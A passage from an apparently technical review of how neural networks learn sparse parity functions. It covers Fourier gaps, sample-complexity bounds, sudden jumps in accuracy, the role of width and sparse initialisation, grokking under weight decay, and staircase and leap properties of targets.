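Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two coefficients the Fourier gap, $\gamma$. For majority it is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. To find the relevant bits, a learner must estimate each slope to within $\gamma/2$. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, this takes about $1/\gamma^2$ examples, or roughly $n^{k-1}$. With 51 bits and $k=2$, the gap is 0.055 and $1/\gamma^2$ is about 330. With $k=4$, the gap is 0.0011 and $1/\gamma^2$ is about 870,000. The learner needs more examples still,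 by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $n$, to limit the risk of misjudging one of the many slopes.

This is consistent with the limit on gradients in the previous section. For 51 bits and $k=2$, the squares of this neuron's slopes add up to 0.0064, about a third of the 0.02 that the limit allows. A plain ReLU neuron therefore picks up a good part of the weak signal available from a parity.

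Goel uses the gap to explain two of the observations about random search. Even with a lucky draw, a network needs about $1/\gamma^2$ examples before the signal stands out from the noise, so no run finishes very early. The starting weights matter because the size of the gap depends on them.

For odd $k$, the neuron in this example receives no signal. Majority's output reverses when every input bit flips, so its coefficients on sets of even size are all zero, including those on sets of $k-1$ and $k+1$ bits. Adding a constant to the neuron's sum breaks this symmetry. Barak and colleagues found that some of their configurations failed for odd $k$ without such constants.

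### From the gap to a trained network

Barak and colleagues then prove that a full two-layer ReLU network can learn a sparse parity this way. Each starting weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which changes the signs of the slopes from one neuron to the next but not their sizes.

Training begins with one step on the hidden weights, using a very large batch. A weight decay of 1 in this step erases the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. In a neuron whose relevant weights began with suitable signs, all $k$ relevant weights are now close to $1/(2k)$, and the irrelevant ones are close to zero. The neuron responds almost entirely to the sum of the relevant bits. Such neurons with different biases bend at different values of that sum, and the output layer can combine them into the zigzag that computes parity. The hidden weights then stay fixed, so training the output layer has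 no bad local minima.

The network needs a width on the order of $2^k k$, times a logarithmic factor. This width does not grow with $n$, because extra neurons only ensure that some start with the right signs on the $k$ relevant bits.

The batch size is much less realistic. The proof uses about $n^k$ examples per batch, which for a 4-bit parity of 51 bits is nearly 7 million before constants and logarithms, while the experiments succeeded with as few as one example per step. The proof also needs an even $k$ and specially paired starting weights. Because the relevant bits emerge in a single step, it does not describe the slow growth over thousands of steps that happens during a plateau.

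### Why the improvement is sudden

To follow the whole course of training, Barak and colleagues used a simplified network, the disjoint PolyNet. It divides the input into $k$ equal blocks, computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block, and multiplies the $k$ sums. They assume that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. This is a fairly modest hint. For 30 bits and $k=3$, it cuts the number of possible sets of relevant bits from 4,060 to 1,000.

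Multiplying out the $k$ sums gives a weighted sum of parities, and only one of these is the target. Its weight is the product of the $k$ relevant weights. All the other parities are uncorrelated with the label, so under the correlation loss the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, it is minus the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. If all the relevant weights start at the same value $w$ and the steps are very small, training follows the equation

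$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

For $k=3$ and a starting value of 1, the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. The weight reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. Growth speeds up because each relevant weight, as it grows, increases the slope on the others.

Accuracy depends on how $w$ compares with the irrelevant weights, which stay at their starting value. Suppose each block has 101 bits and every weight starts at 1. The 100 irrelevant bits in a block add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. Approximating this by a normal distribution gives the following accuracies:

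| Time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100.0% |

By time 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. Each block's sum already has the same sign as its relevant bit 58% of the time, which would be easy to notice. But the network multiplies the three sums, so one wrong sign makes the answer wrong, and most of the advantage over chance is lost. Accuracy stays near chance until all three blocks are fairly reliable, and by then the weights are growing very fast.

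In this example, the network spends about 71% of its training time below 51% accuracy. With blocks of 10,001 bits, the share is 97%. Barak and colleagues prove that, for $k \ge 3$, this share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. Neither the equation nor the table involves chance, so a smooth and predictable process can produce a sudden jump in accuracy.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" also proves that the disjoint PolyNet learns when trained by ordinary SGD with any batch size, even a single example. Training takes at most about $(n/k)^{2k-1}$ steps, with a learning rate that changes along the way. Unlike the result for ReLU networks, this one covers small batches, but its exponent is almost twice the one in the SQ bound. ReLU networks also learn less uniformly than PolyNets. Their neurons find the relevant bits at different times, so accuracy sometimes rises in several stages.

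### What later work proved

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) closed the gap between the number of examples in the ReLU proof and the SQ bound. The earlier proof uses about $n^{k+1}$ examples, and the new one uses about $n^{k-1}$. For a parity of 3 bits out of 50, those expressions come to 6.25 million and 2,500, although the second omits large constants and logarithmic factors. Counting one query per hidden weight per example gives a total of about $n^k$ queries, which matches the SQ bound up to logarithmic factors.

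They use the nonlinearity $z^k$, for which the population gradient on irrelevant weights is exactly zero. They also replace each gradient component by its sign, and treat components with magnitude below a threshold as zero so that sampling noise has no effect. All weights start at +1 or −1. At every step, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta$. In half of the neurons on average, the gradient exactly offsets this decay for the relevant weights, so they stay at +1 or −1 while the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the irrelevant weights fall below 0.01 after 44 steps. In the other half, the gradient also pushes the relevant weights towards zero, and these neurons stop contributing to the output.

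Small experiments agreed with the theory. Over 10 runs, average test accuracy was 99.7% when 2 of the 8 input bits were relevant, 97.8% for 3 of 16, and 96.9% for 4 of 20.

So a form of SGD can reach the SQ bound. But the method depends on choices that a practitioner would rarely make, one of which, $z^k$, builds the number of relevant bits into the network. It also needs batches of about $n^{k-1}$ examples. For $k=2$, Kou and colleagues credit Glasgow (2023) with proving a result in a more standard setting, where SGD can train a narrow ReLU network with the logistic loss on about $n$ examples, again ignoring logarithms. Another 2023 result in their comparison, by Suzuki and coauthors, needs only about $n$ examples for any fixed $k$, but the network's width and the number of steps grow exponentially with $n$.

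The usual starting weights, drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, remain difficult to analyse for general $k$. A proof would need lower bounds on Fourier coefficients to show that the relevant slopes are large enough, and mathematicians know much less about lower bounds than about upper bounds. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps exactly for 15-bit inputs and found that a reasonable share of random neurons had gaps comparable to majority's. However, they used a looser definition of the gap, which requires only the largest relevant slope to exceed the irrelevant ones. The exponential bound that Shoshani and Shamir proved for Gaussian weights is a serious obstacle for long parities but has little bearing on $k=3$.

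The theory also doesn't account for training with small batches. Over many small steps, the weights drift from their starting values, which changes the gradient. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift explains why training times worsened for longer strings. But the drift can also help. In a neuron with a sine activation, the Fourier gap started somewhat smaller than the majority function's and grew during training, which none of their theorems predicts.

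*The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that large-batch results carry over. Each input string is generated from the previous one by a random walk, so consecutive examples are similar. The paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn any parity of fixed size $k$ from such data in a number of steps proportional to $n$, if the loss uses consecutive examples together. Networks trained on large batches with losses that treat each example separately failed to learn the parity, but a four-layer network that received one example at a time learned it with the ordinary squared loss, a case the theory does not cover.

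Much of the theory still analyzes networks whose layers are trained one after the other. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) calls this a common choice and uses it to show how much the difficulty depends on the bits being uniformly random. If each bit has its own random bias, the label usually becomes correlated with individual relevant bits. About $n^2$ examples are then enough to learn any target that depends on $k$ bits, whatever $k$ is, as long as the biases don't shrink as $n$ grows.

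Training a deeper network layer by layer can also fail where training all its layers together succeeds. Barak and colleagues trained three-layer networks whose neurons square their sums. A single squaring layer cannot represent a parity of more than two bits, and its population gradient is zero when it is trained alone on a 4-bit parity. When all the layers were trained together, the network learned 4-bit parities on inputs of up to 30 bits within 20,000 steps in all 10 runs, even with only two neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The signal for the first layer must come through the layers above it, so the one-neuron calculation can't explain this case.

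*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) connects each neuron to a small pool of $s$ input bits instead of all $n$. The useful Fourier coefficient then has size $s^{-(k-1)/2}$ rather than $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so coarser measurements can detect it. But a neuron helps detect a relevant bit only if its pool contains the other $k-1$ relevant bits. For $k=3$, reducing the pool from 100 bits to 10 makes the signal ten times stronger, but a random pool contains a given pair of bits less than 1% of the time, so the network needs many more neurons.

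### Measuring progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity computed from the state of training that helps predict how much longer training will take. A pure random search has no such measure, because the expected remaining time after a million failed guesses is the same as at the start.

For parity, the most direct measure is the size of the relevant weights. In the experiments these grew throughout the plateau, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the irrelevant weights. Plotting them requires knowing which bits are relevant, so Barak and colleagues also tracked a quantity that does not, the largest change in any weight since the start:

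$$\rho_t = \max_i \left| w_{t,i} - w_{0,i} \right| .$$

The reasoning behind it comes from the Fourier gap. Each weight moves like a random walk, but the relevant ones also drift steadily in one direction. After $t$ steps, the random part is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$ in size and the drift is $\beta t$, so the drift eventually exceeds it, however small $\beta$ is. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the two are equal after 10,000 steps. In the experiments, $\rho_t$ was clearly different from its values when training on random labels, even while the loss and accuracy were flat.

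Finding such a measure rules out a search with no memory, but it does not prove the Fourier-gap explanation. Barak and colleagues point out that a program that checks every set of $k$ bits in a fixed order also has a progress measure, namely the number of sets it has checked.

A measure that works for one training method may also be less informative for another. In Kou and colleagues' method, the relevant weights of the useful neurons never move, and weight decay shrinks the irrelevant ones at the same rate whether or not the labels carry information. The largest weight change in a useful neuron would therefore be the same as in training on noise. Only the neurons that drop out would differ, because their relevant weights shrink faster than under weight decay alone. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights in the useful neurons would show the progress directly, but a researcher would need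 to know how the method works to choose that measure.

Parity is a favourable case for finding hidden progress because theory supplies both the answer and the likely route to it. Researchers have found similar signals in small transformers, again on tasks they had chosen. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a shallow transformer to compute sums over a moving window of its input. A measure of progress in the model's attention, which determines which parts of the input it uses at each point, rose gradually before the loss suddenly fell. During the plateau the model also tended to repeat its outputs, and its internal representations of different positions became nearly identical. An observer could spot these two signs of a plateau without knowing the solution, but they don't by themselves show how close the plateau is to ending.

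The paper notes that there is still no unified account of what happens in transformers during such plateaus. When nobody understands how a model performs a skill, researchers can analyse the finished model first and then look for the same structure in earlier versions. They can also search thousands of internal quantities for one that rises before the loss falls, but with that many candidates some will do so by coincidence, and only new training runs can show which ones predict the drop.

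## Learning from a fixed dataset: width, luck and delayed generalisation

If every training step uses fresh examples, training can continue until even a weak signal stands out from the noise. Repeating the same few thousand examples doesn't have this effect, because the chance patterns in the sample repeat too.

### Four resources in one bound

Edelman and colleagues asked what can make up for a shortage of examples. They started from the statistical query bound and rewrote it to include the main things a practitioner can spend. Training fails on at least one $(n,k)$ parity if

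$$\frac{P\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $P$ is the number of adjustable weights in the network.
- $T$ is the number of training steps.
- $\tau$ is the largest error allowed in any slope of the gradient. Reaching this precision takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so $1/\tau^2$ stands for the amount of data.
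- $\delta$ is the probability of success over the random choice of starting weights.
- $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of candidate sets.

Here, "fails" means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weights after $T$ steps contain no information about which bits are relevant.

For $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 candidate sets, so the right-hand side is 9,800. A network with 10 hidden neurons has 521 weights. If it trains for 1,000 steps on about 100 examples, $PT/\tau^2$ is about 52 million, so the bound does not rule out success. With 25 relevant bits, the right-hand side rises to $6.3 \times 10^{13}$, and for at least one target the same training has less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking up any information.

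The bound therefore rules out very little at $n=50$ and $k=3$. It does not rule out even a single step on 19 examples, which nobody would expect to work. It is more useful for showing that the resources multiply, so more of one can in principle offset a shortage of another. Going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies the number of triples by about eight, and eight times as many examples or steps would make up for that. Luck can also substitute for other resources, since a setup that works in one run out of a hundred needs only a hundredth of them, but it takes about a hundred attempts.

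### Wide layers and lucky neurons

Edelman and colleagues prove that widening a two-layer ReLU network can let it learn from fewer examples if each hidden neuron starts with only a few nonzero weights. For each neuron, they pick $s$ of the $n$ input bits at random, then set the weights on those bits to 1 and all its other input weights to 0. All the weights can change during training.

A neuron is lucky if its $s$ bits include all $k$ relevant ones. As with the small input pools in the previous section, this strengthens the useful signal, and the number of examples needed to detect it falls from about $n^{k-1}$ to about $s^{k-1}$. For $n=50$, $k=3$ and $s=10$, it falls from 2,500 to 100, ignoring constants. But a set of 10 bits contains only 120 of the 19,600 possible triples, so about one neuron in 163 is lucky. The chance that a layer contains at least one lucky neuron is 46% with 100 neurons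 and 99.8% with 1,000.

In this sense, width acts as a parallel search. Each neuron is a separate attempt that needs its own amount of data to succeed, all the attempts use the same examples, and the luckiest neurons determine how much data the network needs.

For even $k$, the theorem requires a width of about $(n/s)^k$ and about $s^{k-1} n^2 \log n$ examples, ignoring factors that depend only on $k$. With $k=4$, halving $s$ cuts the number of examples to an eighth but requires 16 times as many neurons. If $s$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the width need not grow with $n$, but the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $n^{k+1}$, as in the earlier proof by Barak and colleagues. If $s$ stays constant as $n$ grows, about $n^2 \log n$ examples are enough, but the width grows as $n^k$.

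Starting neurons with $s < k$ nonzero weights can also help. If a neuron's $s$ bits are all relevant, training only has to find the other $k-s$. The theorem for this case is weaker, because it shows only that some part of the network approximately computes the parity after one gradient step. It doesn't show that further training would make the whole network use that part.

Width can replace data only when training changes what the hidden neurons respond to. Much of the theory of very wide networks describes a case where this doesn't happen. Under certain scalings of the weights, the hidden weights barely move, and training only reweights the features that were there at the start. More neurons then add more fixed features, which doesn't help find the relevant bits. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed set of features, however large, can fit sparse parities accurately from fewer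 than about $n^k$ examples, which is about 125,000 for 3 bits out of 50.

Edelman and colleagues ran experiments well beyond the cases in the proofs, training about 200,000 networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 and datasets of 100 to a million examples. They kept the other training settings the same. In one set of experiments, the inputs had $n = 100$ bits, $k = 3$ of them relevant, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wide networks reached perfect accuracy on new strings with far fewer than $n^k$ (here, a million) examples. Extra neurons raised the success rate and reduced the number of examples and steps needed. This was also true with ordinary dense starting weights, which the theorems don't cover.

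Sparse starting weights improved all of these results further, and in smaller tests two nonzero weights per neuron worked best. With 3 relevant bits out of 100, about one neuron in 1,650 starts with both of its nonzero weights on relevant bits, so a layer of 10,000 neurons has about six such neurons.

Classical learning theory would predict that width has the opposite effect, because a larger model has more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample. In some narrower networks, the success rate and training time got worse as the dataset grew, before improving again. Wider networks did not show this reversal.

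### Why width matters more when data is scarce

These results seem to conflict with the fresh-data experiments, in which Barak and colleagues found that widening the network from one neuron to 3 million did not speed up learning much. If width helps because the neurons search in parallel, the extra neurons should have helped there too.

The likely explanation is that the neurons' data requirements differ by a limited factor. Suppose that a typical neuron has a Fourier gap of 0.01 and that one neuron in a thousand has a gap of 0.03. Since a neuron needs roughly one over the square of its gap in examples, the typical neuron needs about 10,000 and the lucky one about 1,100. With fresh data, both eventually see enough examples. Adding neurons, even millions of them, can speed up training by a factor of nine at most.

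With the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, the typical neuron's signal stays below the sampling noise however long training lasts, while the lucky neuron's signal stands out. A network of 100 neurons has about a 10% chance of containing a lucky one, and a network of 10,000 almost certainly does. Width therefore determines whether the network learns, whereas with fresh data it only changed how long learning took. This picture is simplified because the gaps change as the weights move, but it suggests why sparse starting weights make width more valuable: they increase the differences between neurons.

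*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* turns the exchange between width and precision into a formula. Counting neurons would be misleading, since a thousand identical neurons amount to one attempt. The paper instead defines an effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden neurons' responses to a chosen accuracy. The smallest effective width at which the gradient reveals anything about the target is roughly

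$$R \approx n^{k-1}\tau^2,$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. For 3 bits out of 50, this is $2{,}500\,\tau^2$. At a precision of 0.1, which takes about 100 fresh examples, the hidden layer needs an effective width of about 25. At 0.02, which takes about 2,500 examples, an effective width of about 1 is enough.

The formula applies to an idealised learner that receives slopes with worst-case errors and cannot change its hidden weights if every slope it receives is zero. The formula also ignores differences between neurons that come only from the signs of their weights. The accompanying experiments are tiny, with 3 relevant bits out of 5 to 11. Their results roughly match the predicted growth in $n$, using an estimate of effective width that may be too high.

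In the 2026 experiments with 10 bits, networks with a greater effective width fitted the training set sooner across the whole range, but the time they took to generalise fell only up to a point and then rose. Edelman and colleagues saw no such reversal, but they varied the number of neurons, whereas the 2026 experiments varied the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay. The 2026 paper's hypothesis is that the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to change the hidden layer.

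### Sixteen real datasets

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether wide layers and sparse starting weights help on real tabular data, in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as age or income. Neural networks often do worse on such data than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree typically splits the data on one column at a time, so it can easily ignore irrelevant columns.

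The 16 classification tasks came from a benchmark that Grinsztajn and coauthors assembled in 2022 to study this gap. They identified three features of tabular data that cause trouble for neural networks, all of which sparse parity shares: individual columns are meaningful on their own, so mixing them loses that meaning; many columns are uninformative; and a small change in the input can abruptly change the correct answer.

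The networks had between 100 and 30,000 neurons per layer, with dense or sparse starting weights. The researchers trained them on progressively smaller fractions of each dataset to imitate a shortage of data. Wider networks almost always had lower test error. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, most clearly when the training set was orders of magnitude smaller than the original. The best networks did better than tuned random forests on some tasks and worse on others.

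Greater width and sparse starting weights helped on parity and also on tabular data that was not generated from a parity. The methods therefore transferred, but this is weaker evidence that the same mechanism is at work. Edelman and colleagues take the benefit of width as a sign of parallel search, but larger networks often do better for other reasons, and sparse starting weights should help wherever most columns are irrelevant. Single columns in a real table also often correlate with the answer, which never happens in parity with more than one relevant bit. The researchers chose tabular data because it resembles parity, so the result is little evidence about images or text. They call the benchmarks preliminary and note that it is hard to compare neural networks fairly with tree-based methods.

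### Grokking on parity

When the dataset was close to the smallest size that still allowed success, Edelman and colleagues' networks often needed far more training steps, and some of them showed grokking. In grokking, training accuracy reaches 100% early, but accuracy on new strings stays near 50% before it finally jumps. Someone watching only the training accuracy would conclude that learning was over. During a plateau with fresh data, by contrast, accuracy is near 50% on all strings.

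Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside networks during this delay. They used 40-bit strings with 3 relevant bits, 1,000 training examples and a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. Identifying the three bits takes far fewer than 1,000 examples, but a network with about 42,000 weights can also fit the examples in ways unrelated to those bits.

To find out which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights. They removed neurons from the smallest upwards and counted how many were needed to reproduce the full network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, it ended at 6 three times and 8 twice.

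Merrill and colleagues then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their weights were on average about the same size as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank. The small group could reproduce the network's predictions by itself only after the jump. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training examples and a sparse one that computes the parity.

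Eight neurons are enough to give each of the eight three-bit patterns its own detector, and a more compact design needs only six. These sizes match those observed, which suggests that the networks had learned similar solutions, although Merrill and colleagues present this as speculation. Four neurons would also be enough, but no run ended with so few.

The timing fits the idea of a competition well, but it does not show that the growth of the sparse group causes the jump, since they happen at the same time. The test set had only 100 strings, so a network that was wrong on 1% of inputs would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

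### Weight decay and the shift to learned features

Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the other neurons to weight decay. While the training error is large, it dominates the gradient. Once the network fits its examples, the error contributes little to the gradient, and weight decay becomes the main influence. Computing the parity takes fewer large weights than fitting 1,000 examples through their accidental features, so weight decay favours the parity.

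Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, varied the strength of weight decay. The training set had 1,200 strings of 30 bits, and the first three bits determined the label. They trained more than a thousand networks, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight decay, the networks fitted the training set but never generalised. A moderate amount produced grokking. With more, training and test error fell together. With too much, the networks learned nothing.

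Just before generalisation, the error on the training set rose slightly, as one would expect if the network was trading some fit for smaller weights. Most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other. Test accuracy rose sharply when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant bits. As in the plateau with fresh data, a gradual change in the weights produced a sudden change in accuracy.

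How sparse a network becomes also depends partly on the form of the weight penalty. Pearce and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to push many of them to exactly zero. The more common penalty on the sum of their squares left redundant neurons in the solution.

Another account emphasises the change from fixed features to feature learning. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Kumar and coauthors that develops this account. A network first fits the training set by reweighting the features it started with. If those features suit the task poorly, it generalises only later, once training has changed the hidden layer. The delay requires enough data for the network to learn useful features eventually, but little enough that it can fit the training set without them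 first. Kumar and coauthors produced the delay using plain gradient descent without weight decay, so grokking doesn't always require weight decay.

This account is also consistent with Merrill and colleagues' networks. With 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 examples, the output layer has one weight per example, so it may be able to fit the examples before the hidden weights have changed much. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, fitting with fixed features becomes easy beyond roughly this point, where effective width equals the number of examples.

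Merrill and colleagues got similar results with a tenth of the weight decay, and with 4 relevant bits instead of 3. But all of these runs used weight decay, so they cannot show whether the sparse group would have taken over without it. Training the same networks with no weight decay would test this, and freezing the hidden weights would show how much of the early fit is possible without feature learning.

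The accounts are largely compatible on parity. The network can fit the sample with its starting features while a few neurons slowly learn the relevant bits, and weight decay can then remove what is left of the first solution. The accounts differ over whether the length of the delay depends on how fast weight decay shrinks the old weights or how fast the hidden layer learns new features. Pearce and colleagues' results suggest that weight decay controls the delay in their networks, but this may not be true of other networks.

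### How much depends on the setup

Leon repeated Merrill and colleagues' experiment with the same numbers of bits, examples and neurons, running each configuration 20 times. On average, the standard network fitted the training set after 70 epochs, or passes through the data, and reached perfect test accuracy after 137.

He then added two mechanisms modelled on the brain. One kept only the largest 35% of the connections between the inputs and the hidden layer and revised the selection every 10 epochs. The other made neurons harder to activate if they had been active too often and easier if they had been active too rarely. With both, the network fitted the training set after 19 epochs and generalised after 22. The sparse connections alone cut the time to perfect test accuracy to 43 epochs, and the activity control alone cut it to 69.

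Leon interprets this as support for the idea that forming a small subnetwork speeds up grokking. The sparse connections may also have created lucky neurons. If the first selection is random, each neuron connects to an average of 14 of the 40 bits, and around 4% of neurons, or about 40 in a layer of 1,000, connect to all three relevant bits. Training would then have fewer irrelevant bits to rule out for each of these neurons. Sparse connections may also make it harder to fit the sample by accident, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

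*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found no delay in generalisation. The strings had 20 bits, 3 of them relevant, and the training sets had about 2,000 or 300 examples. Networks trained with Adam on the whole training set at each step reached perfect test accuracy with both training set sizes.

| Experiment | Relevant bits | Training examples | Delay before generalising |
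|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | 3 of 40 | 1,000 | Long |
| Pearce and colleagues | 3 of 30 | 1,200 | None, long or endless, depending on weight decay |
| Leon, standard network | 3 of 40 | 1,000 | 67 epochs |
| Leon, with both mechanisms | 3 of 40 | 1,000 | 3 epochs |
| Sager and colleagues | 3 of 20 | About 300 or 2,000 | None |

The amount of data does not explain these differences by itself. Dividing the number of examples by $n^{k-1}$, roughly the number a dense neuron needs, gives 0.6 for Merrill and colleagues and 0.75 for the smaller dataset of Sager and colleagues, yet only Merrill and colleagues found a delay. The choice of optimiser doesn't explain the differences either. In some additional tests with Adam, Leon found that generalisation sometimes came later than with SGD, or did not happen during the run. The experiments also differ in string length, batch size and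 other settings, so they cannot show which difference matters most.

Sager and colleagues mainly asked whether a network needs a small group of neurons to compute the rule. They rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong training signal. They then measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread across neurons, using a score that is 1 when all neurons have equally large outgoing weights and close to 0 when a few neurons have nearly all the weight. On parity with 2,000 examples, the rescaling raised this score from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. With 300 examples, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.89, and accuracy fell only to 98.8%.

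These parity networks generalised without a delay, so they aren't a direct test of Merrill and colleagues' account of grokking. But Sager and colleagues found the same result on modular addition, where the answer wraps around as on a clock, and there the networks did grok. With ordinary training, the computation became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay, much as Merrill and colleagues had seen on parity. With equalised gradients, it stayed spread across almost the whole layer, and the networks still generalised, though their test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

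A network with evenly spread weights can still have neurons it doesn't need. One modular-addition network had almost perfectly even outgoing weights, yet it kept 95% test accuracy after researchers cut the layer from 2,048 neurons to about 170. The ordinary network needed only about 73. A network may therefore always contain a fairly small group of neurons that would be enough on their own, but it can generalise without that group dominating the layer.

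## Targets that can be learned one piece at a time

In a pure parity, finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help the network. Many other functions of the same bits are much easier to learn, because each bit the network finds strengthens the signal for the next.

### Two targets on the same three bits

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared a parity of three bits with a sum that contains it:

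$$h_1(x) = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad h_2(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both targets depend on the same three bits, which the learner has to find among the $n$ input bits. A method that only reweights fixed features needs on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either target. The values of $h_2$ are ±1 and ±3, so for that target the network has to predict a number, not just a sign.

A single neuron shows why gradient descent finds $h_2$ easier. Suppose the neuron computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, the sum of the weighted input bits passed through a nonlinearity, and that training uses the correlation loss. For a target $h$, gradient descent then changes the weight $w_i$ at the rate

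$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)\right],$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. Take $\sigma(z) = e^z$, whose slope near zero is about $1 + z + z^2/2$, and start all the weights at zero.

At the start, the slope is 1 for every input, so the rate for $w_i$ is the target's Fourier coefficient on bit $i$ alone. For $h_2$, this coefficient is 1 for bit 1 and 0 for every other bit, so only $w_1$ grows.

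By the time $w_1$ reaches 0.5, the slope is about $1.125 + 0.5x_1$, so it now depends on $x_1$. In the rate for $w_2$, the $0.5x_1$ part multiplies $x_2$ and picks out the target's $x_1x_2$ term, so the rate has risen from zero at the start to 0.5.

Once $w_2$ has also reached 0.5, the squared part of the slope contributes $0.25x_1x_2$. Multiplying this by $x_3$ gives $0.25x_1x_2x_3$, which matches the target's term $x_1x_2x_3$, so $w_3$ grows at a rate of 0.25. The weights on irrelevant bits stay at zero throughout, because no term of the target contains those bits.

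For $h_1$, each relevant weight grows at a rate of about the product of the other two, as in the disjoint PolyNet, so if all the weights start at zero, they stay there. Real networks start with small random weights, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.1 for 100 bits. Each relevant weight of $h_1$ therefore starts growing at a rate of about 0.01, a hundredth of the initial rate for $w_1$ under $h_2$.

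### The staircase property

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each term adds at most one bit that has not appeared before. The target $h_2$ has the property, and so does $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, because the first four terms add one bit each and the last adds none. The target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ does not have it, because $x_3x_4$ adds two new bits wherever it is placed in the order.

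The name comes from a 2021 paper in which Abbe and coauthors showed that neural networks can learn functions like $h_2$, whose terms form a chain. They used sparsely connected networks and an unusual training method. The 2022 paper covers ordinary two-layer networks, in the limit where they are very wide and SGD takes many small steps on fresh examples. Abbe and colleagues prove that such a network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to $n$ only if the target has the merged-staircase property. They also prove the converse for almost every choice of coefficients.

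In one experiment, a network of 100 neurons trained on 100-bit strings to learn the target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$. It learned the terms in order from shortest to longest, and its error closely followed the curve predicted for the limit.

The words "almost every" are necessary because of targets such as

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4 .$$

This target has the property, but it is unchanged if we swap bits 1 and 2 and also swap bits 3 and 4. In the limit, training preserves that symmetry, so within each neuron bits 1 and 2 always have equal weights, and so do bits 3 and 4. The network must therefore give $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient. Because the target contains $x_1x_3$ but not $x_2x_3$, the network's error never approaches zero. Changing one of the target's four coefficients would break the symmetry.

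### The leap

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the idea to targets whose terms add several new bits at once. The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Targets with the merged-staircase property have a leap of 1, and a pure parity of $k$ bits has a leap of $k$.

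Their conjecture is that an ordinary fully connected network, trained on one fresh example per step, learns a target with leap $L$ in about

$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as $n$ grows, and it allows for exceptional coefficients like those above.

| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | With $n=100$ | Status for random bits |
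|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $n$ | 100 | Proved for very wide networks |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $n$ | 100 | Conjectured |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 | Conjectured |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 10,000 | Conjectured |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | $n^5$ | 10 billion | Conjectured |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ | 1 | More than $n$ | – | Proved exception for very wide networks |

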